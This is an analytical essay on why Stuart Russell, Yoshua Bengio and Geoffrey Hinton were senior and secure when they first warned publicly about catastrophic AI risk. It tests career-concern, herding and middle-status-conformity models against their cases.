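# Why the first prominent researchers to warn about AI risk were senior and secure

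## Who the three researchers were and how secure they were when they spoke

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale, including through people losing control of it. The idea is nearly as old as the field, which dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that as late as 2010, most of the people who thought superhuman AI might turn out badly were outside the profession.

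Three eminent AI researchers then voiced the worry publicly. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, did so in 2014. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google followed in the spring of 2023. Bengio and Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. This method trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, and ChatGPT and similar systems are built with it.

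All three were senior and secure when they spoke. If only people with little to lose will warn about AI risk, the silence of younger colleagues is weak evidence about what they believe. But the three researchers' security may be a coincidence if they spoke simply because of what they had come to think.

### The three warnings

| | Russell | Bengio | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prominent warning | 19 April 2014: article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | 29 March 2023: signature on an open letter for a six-month pause, then a statement on his own website | 1 May 2023: *New York Times* interview on leaving Google |
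| Earlier public remarks | Conference panel, August 2013; London talk, November 2013 | | CBS interview, 25 March 2023 |
| Age | 51 or 52 | 59 | 75 |
| Post | Professor with an endowed chair at Berkeley; visiting chair in Paris | Full professor at Montreal; scientific director of the institute Mila | Emeritus professor at Toronto; until then a vice president at Google |
| Main prizes by then | Computers and Thought Award (1995); Karlstrom Outstanding Educator Award (2005) | Turing Award (2018) | Turing Award (2018) |
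| Money | Professor's salary; co-author of the field's best-selling textbook | Professor's salary; had passed up higher pay in industry | Sold a three-person company to Google for $44 million |

Russell's article, written with three physicists, was ostensibly a review of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a Berkeley AI professor. It first appeared in the *Huffington Post* and survives in The Independent's reprint, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The article argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. It said that AI's effect depends in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on whether anyone can. It also said that hardly anybody outside a handful of non-profit institutes was doing serious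 research on the problem. Russell regards the article as the point at which he became "publicly committed" to the view that his field might endanger humanity.

Russell had already given this warning in 2013. In his book he describes a talk that November at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience of mostly retired non-scientists, as the first public trial of his ideas. He seems to have misremembered, because he had written in *The Future of AI*, his slides for a conference panel that August, that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford research centre, dates the panel to 9 August, at the main international AI conference, held that year in Beijing.

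So Russell raised the idea with his own profession before he raised it with pensioners in Dulwich or with newspaper readers. The reception was mixed, but the discussion, held in a full hall on a Friday afternoon, was intense and cordial. Joanna Bryson, a panellist, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) that the speakers argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats, and that Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic.

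Bengio's case is less clear-cut than the usual account suggests. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bengio's name heads the letter's list of prominent signatories, and Russell's comes second. Bengio later wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that his opinion had changed and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

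But most of that explanation is about people misusing AI: disinformation, threats to democracy, and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. He acknowledged that someone might build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, and called near-term harms much more tangible. Strictly speaking, his explanation is only partly a warning about catastrophic AI risk.

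By the summer Bengio had gone further. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would reach human-level competence (Bengio 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). In late August he told TIME that he was like someone who learns he has been building a bomb that will kill everyone. TIME first reported that he had spoken out in May 2023 and then corrected the month to March, so "spring 2023" is a safer date for him than any single day.

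Hinton's date has the same problem. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that on 1 May he told the *New York Times* he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. But much of the interview was about fake images, lost jobs and "bad actors". He made his bluntest statement two days later at a conference, where he spoke of an "existential threat" and said it was quite conceivable that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Sara Brown reported both remarks in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

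Hinton had already said something close to this while Google still employed him. In an interview published on 25 March, he was asked about the odds of AI wiping out humanity and answered that it was not inconceivable, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In on the Past and Potential of AI* (2023). The exchange is less solemn in the fuller transcript, *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, where he first put the chance somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and laughed. Hinton never signed the letter, but his interview came four days before Bengio signed it, so Bengio spoke first only if Hinton's resignation counts as his warning.

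### Four things that people run together

Only Hinton fits the phrase "near retirement", which popular explanations of the pattern tend to rely on. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that at 75 it was time to retire, and he was already an emeritus professor. Bengio, at 59, was planning to move his own research towards technical safety. The phrase fits Russell even less. *Stuart Russell*, a biography published some years later by the Bennett School at Cambridge, describes him as still a working Berkeley professor and the director of two research centres. All three men were "established", but that word covers several different kinds of protection.

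Age, status, job security and career horizon are different things, and a person can easily have some without the others. Status is standing in the profession. Job security is protection against losing one's post, and its strongest common form is academic tenure, a permanent university post that the employer cannot end because of unpopular views. A career horizon is the number of working years left in which a damaged reputation could do harm. An obscure lecturer can have tenure, for example, and a celebrated 35-year-old at a start-up can have a long career ahead but no job security.

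Russell had status and job security. Porchlight Books' *About Stuart Russell* gives 1962 as his year of birth and lists him as a former chair of computer science at Berkeley. Much of the profession he was now warning had learned AI from his textbook with Peter Norvig, in print since 1995. But he had perhaps fifteen or twenty years of work ahead, and he would need grants, good students and the goodwill of referees, none of which tenure guarantees. He also had not won a prize on the scale of the Turing Award.

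Bengio was more prominent in 2023 than Russell had been in 2014, and his professorship was as secure. He had taught at Montreal for more than three decades and told TIME that he stayed out of industry to be free in what he did. He had fewer working years ahead of him than Russell had in 2014, but still had many left. He also ran an institute, a position without the protection of his tenured chair.

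In March 2023 Hinton worked for Google, which owed him no academic freedom, so on paper he had less job security than either of the others. His wealth made up for this. Google had paid $44 million for the company he founded with two students, and although he presumably shared that sum with them, he bought an island in Lake Huron's Georgian Bay the same year, at 65, as The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* recounts. He was also near the end of his career, and by May he no longer had an employer to offend.

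A person has reputational security if being thought wrong or foolish would do little harm to their income, job or standing. Hinton came closest to having it fully. Tenure protected Russell's and Bengio's jobs, and with them most of their income. But no contract protects a person's standing, and eminent people have more of it to lose.

### How far each man departed from his colleagues

In 2014 most AI researchers did not treat catastrophic risk as their problem, but by early 2023 many gave it a small but real probability. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of 25 leading researchers had studied the question for the AAAI, the field's main scientific society, which included loss of human control in the panel's remit. Bart Selman, its co-chair, summed up the mood in *Intelligence Explosion*: the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and the warnings, which came from outside AI, seemed too alarmist.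 Five years later he saw a change among "a good fraction" of researchers, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. In the main survey of the time, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at about one in three. That figure probably overstates the profession's worry. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees were the most likely to reply. The evidence for 2023 is better. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts had found a median estimate of 5 per cent for outcomes as bad as human extinction. Its successor, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed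 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet between 38 and 51 per cent gave extinction-level outcomes at least a one-in-ten chance.

Russell therefore departed further from his field's prevailing view, and he did so nine years earlier. When he warned in 2014 that AI might be the last event in human history, a panel from his own field had recently treated such warnings as outsiders' alarmism. He did have a small circle that shared his concern, and by that May he sat with Hawking and Tegmark on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). But few of the circle's public members were AI researchers.

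Bengio and Hinton had more support when they spoke. By the time Hinton's resignation was reported, more than 27,000 people had signed the pause letter, and several leaders of the AAAI had signed a milder letter of their own. The two differed from colleagues in 2023 mainly in their urgency and their willingness to speak of extinction under their own names. Many people in the field still disagreed. In the CBS report of that March, Hinton's former student Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, dismissed talk of runaway general intelligence as overblown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that LeCun, who shared their prize, puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. It also found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which is a reason not to treat the average survey answer as a considered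 judgment.

The first of the three to speak had the longest career ahead of him and no fortune on record, so security alone doesn't easily explain the order in which they spoke.

Four explanations are possible. The first is that security made dissent less risky, because people with tenure, money or few working years left had less to lose if others thought them wrong. The second, which sociologists call middle-status conformity, is that people at the top and bottom of a hierarchy feel freer to dissent than those in the middle. The third is that evidence and conscience changed the three men's minds, and their safe positions had little to do with it. The fourth is a selection effect, in which others spoke earlier but the public listened only to the eminent.

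## The view that security makes dissent cheap

Economists developed the reasoning behind this explanation for managers and forecasters, not scientists. It starts from career concerns, which lead people to act now in ways that will make employers or peers think well of their ability later. If these concerns keep people quiet, those with few of them left should be the first to voice an unpopular opinion.

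### How a reputation hardens

The other models build on Bengt Holmström's "Managerial Incentive Problems", which circulated from 1982 and appeared in a journal in 1999. In Holmström's model, a manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability. Employers see the output, revise their estimate of the manager's ability, and base the next year's pay on that estimate. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the original, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

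The employers' new estimate is a weighted average of their old estimate and the latest observation. The weight on the latest observation is

h_e / (h_t + h_e)

where h_t is the precision of what employers already know and h_e is the precision of a single observation. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so high precision leaves little room for luck.) Every observation adds h_e to the stock of knowledge, so h_t keeps growing while h_e stays the same. If both equal 1 at the start, the first observation has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the twentieth 1/21.

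The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose colleagues rate a researcher's judgement at 100, then hear a public warning they would expect from someone rated 60. The rating falls to 80 if they have heard nothing else from the researcher, but only to about 98 if they have 19 earlier observations. They find the warning equally silly in both cases, but attribute it to a temporary lapse when the researcher has a long record.

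Holmström himself wrote about effort. Employers know that managers work hard to look able, and they allow for it, so the hard work doesn't mislead them. But a manager who stopped would look less able than they are, so managers all keep working hard. Conformity could persist in the same way. Colleagues may know that juniors keep their doubts to themselves and still rate a junior lower for voicing them.

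The pressure fades with age. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, summarized Holmström's result that managers typically work too hard in their early years and not hard enough in their later ones, when the market's belief is "hard to budge" and the manager has "little time to go". A person can have one of these protections without the other, since the first comes from the evidence already behind the belief and the second from having few years left in which a changed belief could matter.

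In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1991) argued that workers further from retirement try harder to improve their reputations because they will benefit for longer. A well-designed contract should therefore tie pay more closely to results as retirement approaches, to make up for this weakening motive. Gibbons and Murphy found this pattern in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance.

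That is only indirect support for the idea that old people speak more freely. *Gibbons Murphy (1992)*, a set of study notes on the model, gives two other reasons why pay should depend more on results later in a career. Employers know more about an older manager's ability, so linking pay to results is less risky, and a young manager needs more insurance against turning out to have low ability. Also, a chief executive who eases off before retirement is very different from a scientist who says something heretical.

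Holmström's formula gives a sense of how much each protection helps. The total damage from the 40-point blunder is the sum of the points it takes off the researcher's rating in each remaining year of work. A newcomer with 30 years ahead loses 20 points in the first year, 13 in the second and 10 in the third, as later work dilutes the mistake, and about 121 in all. A 45-year-old with 19 earlier observations and the same 30 years ahead loses about 36. Someone with that record and only two years left loses fewer than 4. In this example, the track record removes about 70 per cent of the damage, and being close to retirement removes nine-tenths of the rest.

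### What a warning might cost

Tenure does not appear in any of these sums, but a rough calculation can bring it in. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The cost of speaking is the chance that colleagues will think the speaker foolish, times the yearly loss if they do, times the years left in which to suffer it. Distant losses matter less than near ones, so the calculation discounts them at 5 per cent a year:

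cost = p × L × (1 − 1.05^(−T)) / 0.05

Here p is the chance, L the yearly loss and T the number of years left. Let p be 0.5 for everybody.

| | Yearly loss | Years left | Years left, discounted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 20 | 30 | 15.4 | 154 |
| Researcher near retirement, without tenure | 20 | 2 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Tenured professor in mid-career | 4 | 15 | 10.4 | 21 |

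If speaking is worth 50 to each of them, the junior researcher stays silent and the other two speak. The researcher near retirement could lose as much each year as the junior one, but has hardly any working years left. The professor has plenty of years left, but tenure protects the salary, so only things like grants, students and invitations are at risk.

Hinton in 2023 was much like the researcher near retirement, and he also had a fortune. Russell in 2014 and Bengio in 2023 were in the professor's position. Only one of the three men was about to retire, but that doesn't count against the view, because each was secure in at least one way.

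In the example, the researcher near retirement and the professor would both speak even if their colleagues were certain to think them foolish, in which case they would lose 37 and 42 respectively. The junior researcher would speak only if the chance of being thought foolish fell below about one in six.

A celebrated professor might be less free to dissent than an obscure one with the same contract. If the professor is eminent and would lose 10 units of standing a year instead of 4, the expected loss rises to 52, and the professor keeps quiet. The best reply comes from Holmström's formula, which implies that one odd remark shouldn't lower a reputation that far if it rests on thirty years of evidence.

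The junior's figure depends heavily on the assumption that the loss stays at 20 units every year for 30 years. In Holmström's model, later work gradually repairs the damage. If the yearly loss shrinks at the model's rate, from 20 to 13 to 10 and so on, the junior's expected loss is only about 42, which is low enough that the junior speaks too.

The argument therefore holds only if the damage lasts. In academia it may well last, because a hiring or tenure committee makes one decision based on the candidate's record at the time. A candidate who is rejected may never get to produce the later work that would have made up for the blunder. If this is right, junior researchers stay silent less because of reputation in general than because of a few all-or-nothing decisions early in their careers.

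The example also overstates what a junior researcher gains by speaking. It assumes that everyone benefits equally, but a newspaper is much less likely to print a junior researcher's views than a senior one's.

### Why a young researcher cannot simply bet on being right

Holmström's weights apply to good news as well as bad, so if a first observation counts for half of a person's reputation, it can help a career as much as harm it. An ambitious 28-year-old who believes the profession is wrong might then do well to say so early and get credit for it later.

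Some people do face that incentive. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) treats forecasting partly as a contest in which everyone tied for the closest forecast shares the prize. A forecaster who repeats the consensus gains little even when it is right, so contestants do better to anti-herd, which means exaggerating how much they differ from others by giving their own information more weight than it deserves.

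Forecasters also want a reputation for being well informed, which has the opposite effect. It leads to herding, where they move their stated views towards what others say, against their own information. Even people who are confident in their own judgement are tempted to do this.

Suppose, for example, that the profession expects human-level AI in 50 years, and one researcher's own evidence points to 10. She trusts both equally, so her honest estimate is 30. But her colleagues know that she started from the profession's 50, so if she tells them 30, they will work out that her evidence pointed to 10. She thinks 30 is the most likely answer, so she expects her evidence to look wrong by 20 years once the truth is known. She would seem better informed if they believed her evidence had pointed to 30, and to make them believe that, she has to say 40, halfway between 50 and 30.

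Rational colleagues will recognize this and discount what she tells them. Marinovic and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a forecaster who cares only about reputation can credibly convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. Her colleagues learn that she expects human-level AI sooner than they do, but not how much sooner. Her concern for her reputation therefore makes her forecasts less informative. *The Economist* once reported that a sample of London dustmen had done surprisingly well at forecasting the economy, and Marinovic and colleagues remark that the dustmen presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect.

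Forecasters limit this shading because they know events will eventually show who was right. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody could ever observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat the consensus. A warning about catastrophic AI risk comes close to that case. If the catastrophe happens, the institutions that could reward those who foresaw it may not survive, and if it hasn't happened yet, that doesn't show whether the warning was right.

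A young researcher who gave such a warning in 2014 would therefore have hurt her career at once, with little hope that events would prove her right in time to help it. Her best hope was that other researchers would change their minds, and nobody could count on that. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had also shown in 1990 that people have a reason to go along with others, because an error hurts a person's reputation less when many people share it. The economists' argument is thus stronger for AI risk than for most subjects, because an early warning of catastrophe hurts a career immediately and any later benefit is very uncertain.

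### Two models that disagree about age

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the arguments so far, in which the young conform and the old speak freely. The manager in their model makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers have better information and are right to respond to it strongly. Bold moves therefore look like a sign of ability, so young managers exaggerate what they know.

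Later in the project, the same wish to look able makes them stubborn. A sharp change of course would suggest that their earlier information had been poor, so they stick to their old investments even when new evidence counts against them. Prendergast and Stole relate this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with their past actions. The result requires only that others are watching and drawing conclusions about competence. It doesn't depend on how steeply pay rises with reputation or on any special fear of failure.

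If AI researchers behaved like this, young researchers would have raised the alarm first and overstated it, and Hinton and Bengio would have been the last to change their positions. Both had many past judgements to defend, but they publicly reversed themselves sooner than many of their colleagues. Russell's case is a weaker test because he did not present his warning as a retraction.

A defender of the model could answer that it allows old-timers to change their positions, only slowly. If so, whatever led Hinton and Bengio to change theirs must have been strong enough to overcome a bias against changing. This would support the view that evidence changed their minds, but not the view that security did.

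The reversal was also probably not very embarrassing. The two men owed their fame to neural networks. When they announced in 2023 that neural networks had improved faster than they expected, they were admitting a mistake about timing, but the progress also confirmed that they had been right to build their careers on them.

In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) return to the prediction that young managers tend to herd and older ones tend to dissent. In their model, managers herd when they have no private information about their own ability, and anti-herd, or deliberately go against the crowd, when they have enough of it. Managers learn how good they are by doing the job, so a young manager who doesn't know yet follows the crowd. An older manager who knows she is good wants others to know it too, and following the crowd won't show them, because a mediocre manager could do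 the same.

This predicts that senior people will be the dissenters, as the three AI researchers were, but it also means that they overstate what they think. If Russell, Bengio and Hinton spoke because they had little to lose, a listener can take their warnings as honest reports of their opinions, but if they spoke because they wanted to stand out, the listener should assume that each man was privately somewhat less alarmed than he sounded.

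The two models predict different effects of age mainly because they differ on when people learn how able they are. In Prendergast and Stole's model, a manager knows his ability from the start and so shows off immediately. In Avery and Chevalier's, people learn their ability through experience and begin showing off as they do. The second assumption is more realistic for young scientists, because a doctoral student has little idea whether her hunches about the future of AI are any good.

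The anti-herding explanation is much less convincing for the most eminent researchers. Anti-herding benefits only people who know something about their own ability that others don't, and a Turing Award winner's ability is already well known. Hinton didn't need to prove in 2023 that he was clever. He might have wanted to prove that he was also a good judge of AI's effects on humanity, a different skill that his prizes hadn't recognized. But it is hard to see what private evidence of that skill he could have had.

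Prendergast and Stole's model better reflects what observers can see. The market in their model judges managers by their decisions alone and never checks how those decisions turned out, and anyone assessing a warning about AI catastrophe is in roughly the same position. But as Marinovic and colleagues note in comparing the two models, the manager also decides repeatedly about a situation that stays the same. Changing one's mind therefore looks bad because it implies that the earlier decision was a mistake. AI, however, had changed by the spring of 2023, and anyone who revised a forecast then could point to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the public had not seen a year before.

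Marinovic and colleagues add a condition that bears on when each researcher spoke. Departing from the consensus is a useful way to display ability when the consensus starts out firm, but much less so when everybody agrees that the matter is very uncertain. Russell faced something like a firm consensus in 2014, since the AAAI's panel had not long before treated the warnings as outsiders' alarmism. By 2023 the profession had divided, so Bengio and Hinton would have had less to gain from a display of boldness. If any of the three was anti-herding, it was most likely Russell, though nothing in his conduct requires that explanation.

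Holmström's simpler account fits the three men best. Everybody already knew from decades of evidence how able they were, so one unpopular opinion could not change their reputations much. Avery and Chevalier's model is more useful for their junior colleagues, who had good reason to stay with the majority. Prendergast and Stole's model applies best to senior researchers who could safely change their minds in public but don't, a group that the argument about security tends to leave out.

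### What the view predicts

If security is what allowed the three men to speak, then several other things should also be true.

1. While an opinion is still disreputable, the people who voice it under their own names should mostly have tenure, money or few working years left. Less secure researchers who share the opinion should keep it to themselves, and should therefore sound more worried in anonymous surveys than in public. Marinovic and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for economic forecasters, but warn that many of them seem to give the anonymous survey the same figure they have prepared for publication. On Prendergast and Stole's account, by contrast, the first and loudest voices should be young.

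2. People should tend to speak soon after they become secure, for instance when they get tenure, sell a company or retire. Hinton's resignation fits this, although he had said much the same thing five weeks earlier while still on Google's payroll. Russell and Bengio fit it badly. Both had been safe for years before they warned anyone, and a condition that stays the same cannot explain why a man speaks in one year and not in another. Something else must have changed, either in what they believed or in what they thought a warning could achieve.

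3. Security should widen the range of opinions that people express, without pushing them in any particular direction. Marinovic and colleagues expect forecasts to become more varied as forecasters age and worry less about their reputations. A tenured sceptic should be as outspoken as a tenured pessimist, and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is certainly outspoken. If secure researchers turn out to be more worried on average than insecure ones, the low cost of dissent is not the reason.

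4. As an opinion becomes respectable, less secure people should start to voice it. In the worked example the junior researcher joins in once the chance of ridicule drops below about one in six. Every new speaker makes ridicule a little less likely for the next, so the change could come quickly, and the typical speaker should become younger and less established as it does. If worry about AI ever became the orthodox view, the costs would change sides, and the first people to doubt it openly should again be those with the least to lose.

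## The view that the top and bottom of a profession dissent while the middle conforms

Some of the earliest modern warnings about AI came from young people with no standing in machine learning, such as the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the early 2000s. If potential harm to a career decided who spoke, young people without secure posts should have been the last to warn. Middle-status conformity can explain these warnings, because it predicts dissent from the bottom of a hierarchy as well as from the top.

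### Why the middle is cautious

The idea is old in sociology, and Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman gave it its modern form in 2001. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman restate the reasoning in *Betrayal as Market Barrier* (2013). An audience, such as a law firm's clients or a scientist's profession, first decides who is a serious candidate and then chooses among those candidates. People who want to be considered serious do what serious candidates usually do.

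People at the top of a profession have already been accepted, and one unconventional act won't make anyone question whether they belong. People at the bottom won't be accepted whatever they do, so they gain nothing by conforming. People in the middle have been accepted, but not securely, and one unconventional act could make them lose their place.

In 2010, a computer science department might have seen talk of superintelligence from a famous professor as an eccentric interest, but from a newly hired lecturer as a sign of not understanding the subject. Bloggers had no chance of a job there anyway, so the department's opinion gave them no reason to keep quiet.

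Psychologists had an earlier explanation for why groups indulge their leading members. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that each member of a group has a balance of "idiosyncrasy credit", a store of good impressions that lets the member deviate for a while before the group punishes them. Members earn credit by being good at what the group does and through qualities such as status elsewhere. They lose it by deviating, and when it runs out the group stops regarding them as members. Eminent people have more credit, and Hollander thought they probably also lose less of it than a marginal member does for the same act.

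Hollander's reasoning explains why people at the top of the hierarchy dissent, but not why people at the bottom do. It implies that a marginal member who still hopes to stay should be the most careful of all. Members at the bottom are free to dissent only once they have no standing left for the group to take away.

In economics, Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) derives a similar pattern from reputation alone. Managers in this model know their own ability and can choose between the industry's standard method and a better new one. Employers judge managers by comparing them, which reveals ability fairly accurately when everyone uses the standard method, because the same luck affects them all. A manager who innovates is harder to judge. Pay also drops abruptly when performance looks poor enough, as it would if the employer fired the manager.

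In an example with invented numbers, an employer dismisses anyone whose ability appears to be below 40. Under the standard method, the employer's estimate has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 points. The new method improves results by 2 points but raises the typical error to 20 points.

| Manager's true ability | Chance of dismissal, standard method | Chance of dismissal, new method |
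|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 66% |
| 50 | 2% | 27% |
| 90 | almost 0 | 0.5% |

Weak managers benefit from being hard to judge, and outstanding managers are secure enough to accept it. Average managers stick with the worse method because it makes them much less likely to lose their jobs.

Research on AI risk before 2014 was similarly hard to judge. It had few practitioners and no agreed measures of success, so a competent researcher who wanted a permanent post was better off working on a standard problem. But Zwiebel's model is about how people do their work, and it applies less to their opinions. Hinton's interviews in 2023, for example, didn't make his research any harder to evaluate.

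### Law firms, stock analysts and the conditions

Phillips and Zuckerman tested the hypothesis in two markets, according to a summary by Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001). In one, they followed 516 Silicon Valley law firms over the 50 years to 1996 and measured how often they took up family law, a less prestigious field than corporate law. Firms at the top and bottom of the hierarchy were the most willing to offer it.

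For the other test, they matched a ranking of stock analysts with a database of the analysts' recommendations in 1996. Fewer than 5 per cent of the recommendations were to sell. Analysts feared that if they rated a company "sell" they would lose their contacts among its managers, and their own banks wanted its business. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to issue a "sell" rating.

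The analysts are the better parallel for AI researchers, because a "sell" rating is a public warning that annoys people the analyst depends on. However, the share price soon shows whether the analyst was right, and a warning about human extinction has no comparable check. Neither test can show that rank itself made anyone bold, since top analysts might also have had better information.

Phillips and Zuckerman did not expect the pattern everywhere. Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019), in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, complain that later researchers have mostly ignored the conditions that the two set out:

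- The hierarchy must be stable enough for people at the top to feel safe, but people must still be able to fall.
- The audience must use the act in question to tell who belongs. The act must not be so disgraceful that it would ruin even an eminent person.
- People at the bottom must be more or less permanent outsiders, with another audience to turn to. Otherwise they will conform even harder in the hope of getting in.

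The condition about outsiders matters most for AI, because it distinguishes Yudkowsky from a doctoral student in machine learning. Both had low status in the profession, but the student wanted to join it and had no other audience. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that the student was especially free to dissent, which is consistent with the economists' argument about career concerns.

### Inherited status and the fear of falling

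Prato and colleagues found that the pattern holds for some people and reverses for others. They studied the 100 principal conductors of the 27 largest American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969. A conductor counted as conforming in a season if he chose composers whom other conductors had played often in the previous five years. They measured the status he had earned by the number of recordings he had made, giving more weight to those on major labels. Being German or Austrian gave him inherited status, because audiences thought of classical music as a Germanic art.

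Among the German and Austrian conductors, those of middling earned status conformed most, as the hypothesis predicts, but among the rest, those in the middle conformed least. Prato and colleagues suggest that a little-known German could take risks because audiences assumed he belonged, while a celebrated conductor from elsewhere had risen higher than audiences expected and didn't want them to reconsider his standing. Only 15 of the 100 conductors had the inherited advantage, so the evidence for the predicted pattern comes from few people.

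If the finding carries over to science, equally eminent researchers are not equally free to dissent. Prato and colleagues count gender among the sources of inherited status, and Russell, Bengio and Hinton are all men in a male-dominated field. An equally eminent woman might have found it riskier to give the same warning, though three cases cannot show this.

Laboratory work suggests that people in the middle hold back when they could lose rank. *Squeezed in the Middle* (Duguid and Goncalo, 2015) reports an experiment in which 187 students received the title of president, middle manager or assistant, supposedly on the basis of a test. The experimenters told some students that they could move down in rank depending on how they did in the next task, and told the rest that they could not. When rank could fall, middle managers produced about 14 ideas on average, compared with about 23 for both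 presidents and assistants. When it could not, all three groups averaged 18 or 19.

Duguid and Goncalo's results support the claim that fear of losing status makes the middle cautious, but they need replication. The ideas of students cast as threatened middle managers were less novel by more than two standard deviations, which is a remarkably large effect for a made-up job title. Duguid and Goncalo also say they reused the task from an earlier experiment, in which students drew an alien animal, yet they report how many ideas each student generated.

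In another of their experiments, students who had recalled a time when they had middle status produced fewer ideas than the others when they expected feedback that could affect their role in a group, but not when their ideas were anonymous. If AI researchers behave similarly, the gap between what they say in anonymous surveys and in public should be widest among those of middle rank.

Duguid and Goncalo found no such dip in the middle for power, which they define as control over things other people want. Students who remembered having little power produced the fewest ideas, and those who remembered having a lot produced the most. A doctoral student lacks power as well as status, because a supervisor controls their funding and references. An outsider who earns a living elsewhere is in a much better position, because they don't depend on people in the profession for either.

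### Where eminence gives no protection

High status excuses some departures from custom but not others. Phillips and colleagues concluded this after finding that elite law firms that readily took on divorces would not represent injured people suing companies. Of the 19 leading Boston firms they identified, 14 did some family law. None of the 17 that did corporate work represented injured plaintiffs.

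They then interviewed 36 people, including 16 corporate clients of high-status firms. None of the 16 minded if their lawyers also handled divorces, although some found it odd. But 13 said they would consider leaving a firm that took on personal injury cases. "We'd think of them as scumballs," said the chief lawyer of one technology company. The clients objected because injury lawyers sue companies like theirs. Prestige cannot explain the objection, because a survey of Chicago lawyers had ranked personal injury work 32nd of 42 legal fields and divorce last.

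Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish membership norms from loyalty norms. A membership norm is a habit that usually marks someone as able and committed, and an eminent person can break it because other evidence already shows both qualities. A loyalty norm forbids serving the audience's opponents. Eminence doesn't protect someone accused of disloyalty, and it can hurt them, because the betrayal looks greater in someone who had seemed so committed.

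Criticizing an employer's product in public probably breaks a loyalty norm. It helps regulators, rivals and people who might sue, and it carries more weight from a senior scientist who knows the product. It can also be very public, as in an interview with the *New York Times*, and the Boston interviews suggest that publicity matters. Clients reacted more strongly when they thought their own shareholders or directors would hear about the firm's other work and blame them for it.

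Hinton behaved as if he saw the difference between warning about AI in general and criticizing his employer. While he still worked at Google, he made a remark to CBS about extinction, but it was about the whole technology and accused no particular company. His fame could protect him when he made such a remark, but it might not have protected him if he had attacked Google's own systems. He resigned before he spoke freely, and he added that Google had acted very responsibly.

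The distinction is harder to maintain at a company that makes little except advanced AI. An employee there who says that such systems could kill everybody is criticizing the employer's main product, even without naming it. If the hypothesis is right, senior staff at such a company will be no freer to speak than junior staff, and those who want to speak will resign first.

Russell and Bengio had no such employer. They were more like the Boston trial firms, which companies hired for single cases without expecting lasting loyalty. Some of those firms sued companies one month and defended them the next. But Bengio ran a greater risk of seeming disloyal than Russell, because in the pause letter he was asking colleagues in industry to stop some of their work, whereas Russell had mainly asked people in his article to take a problem seriously.

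### How well the hypothesis fits AI

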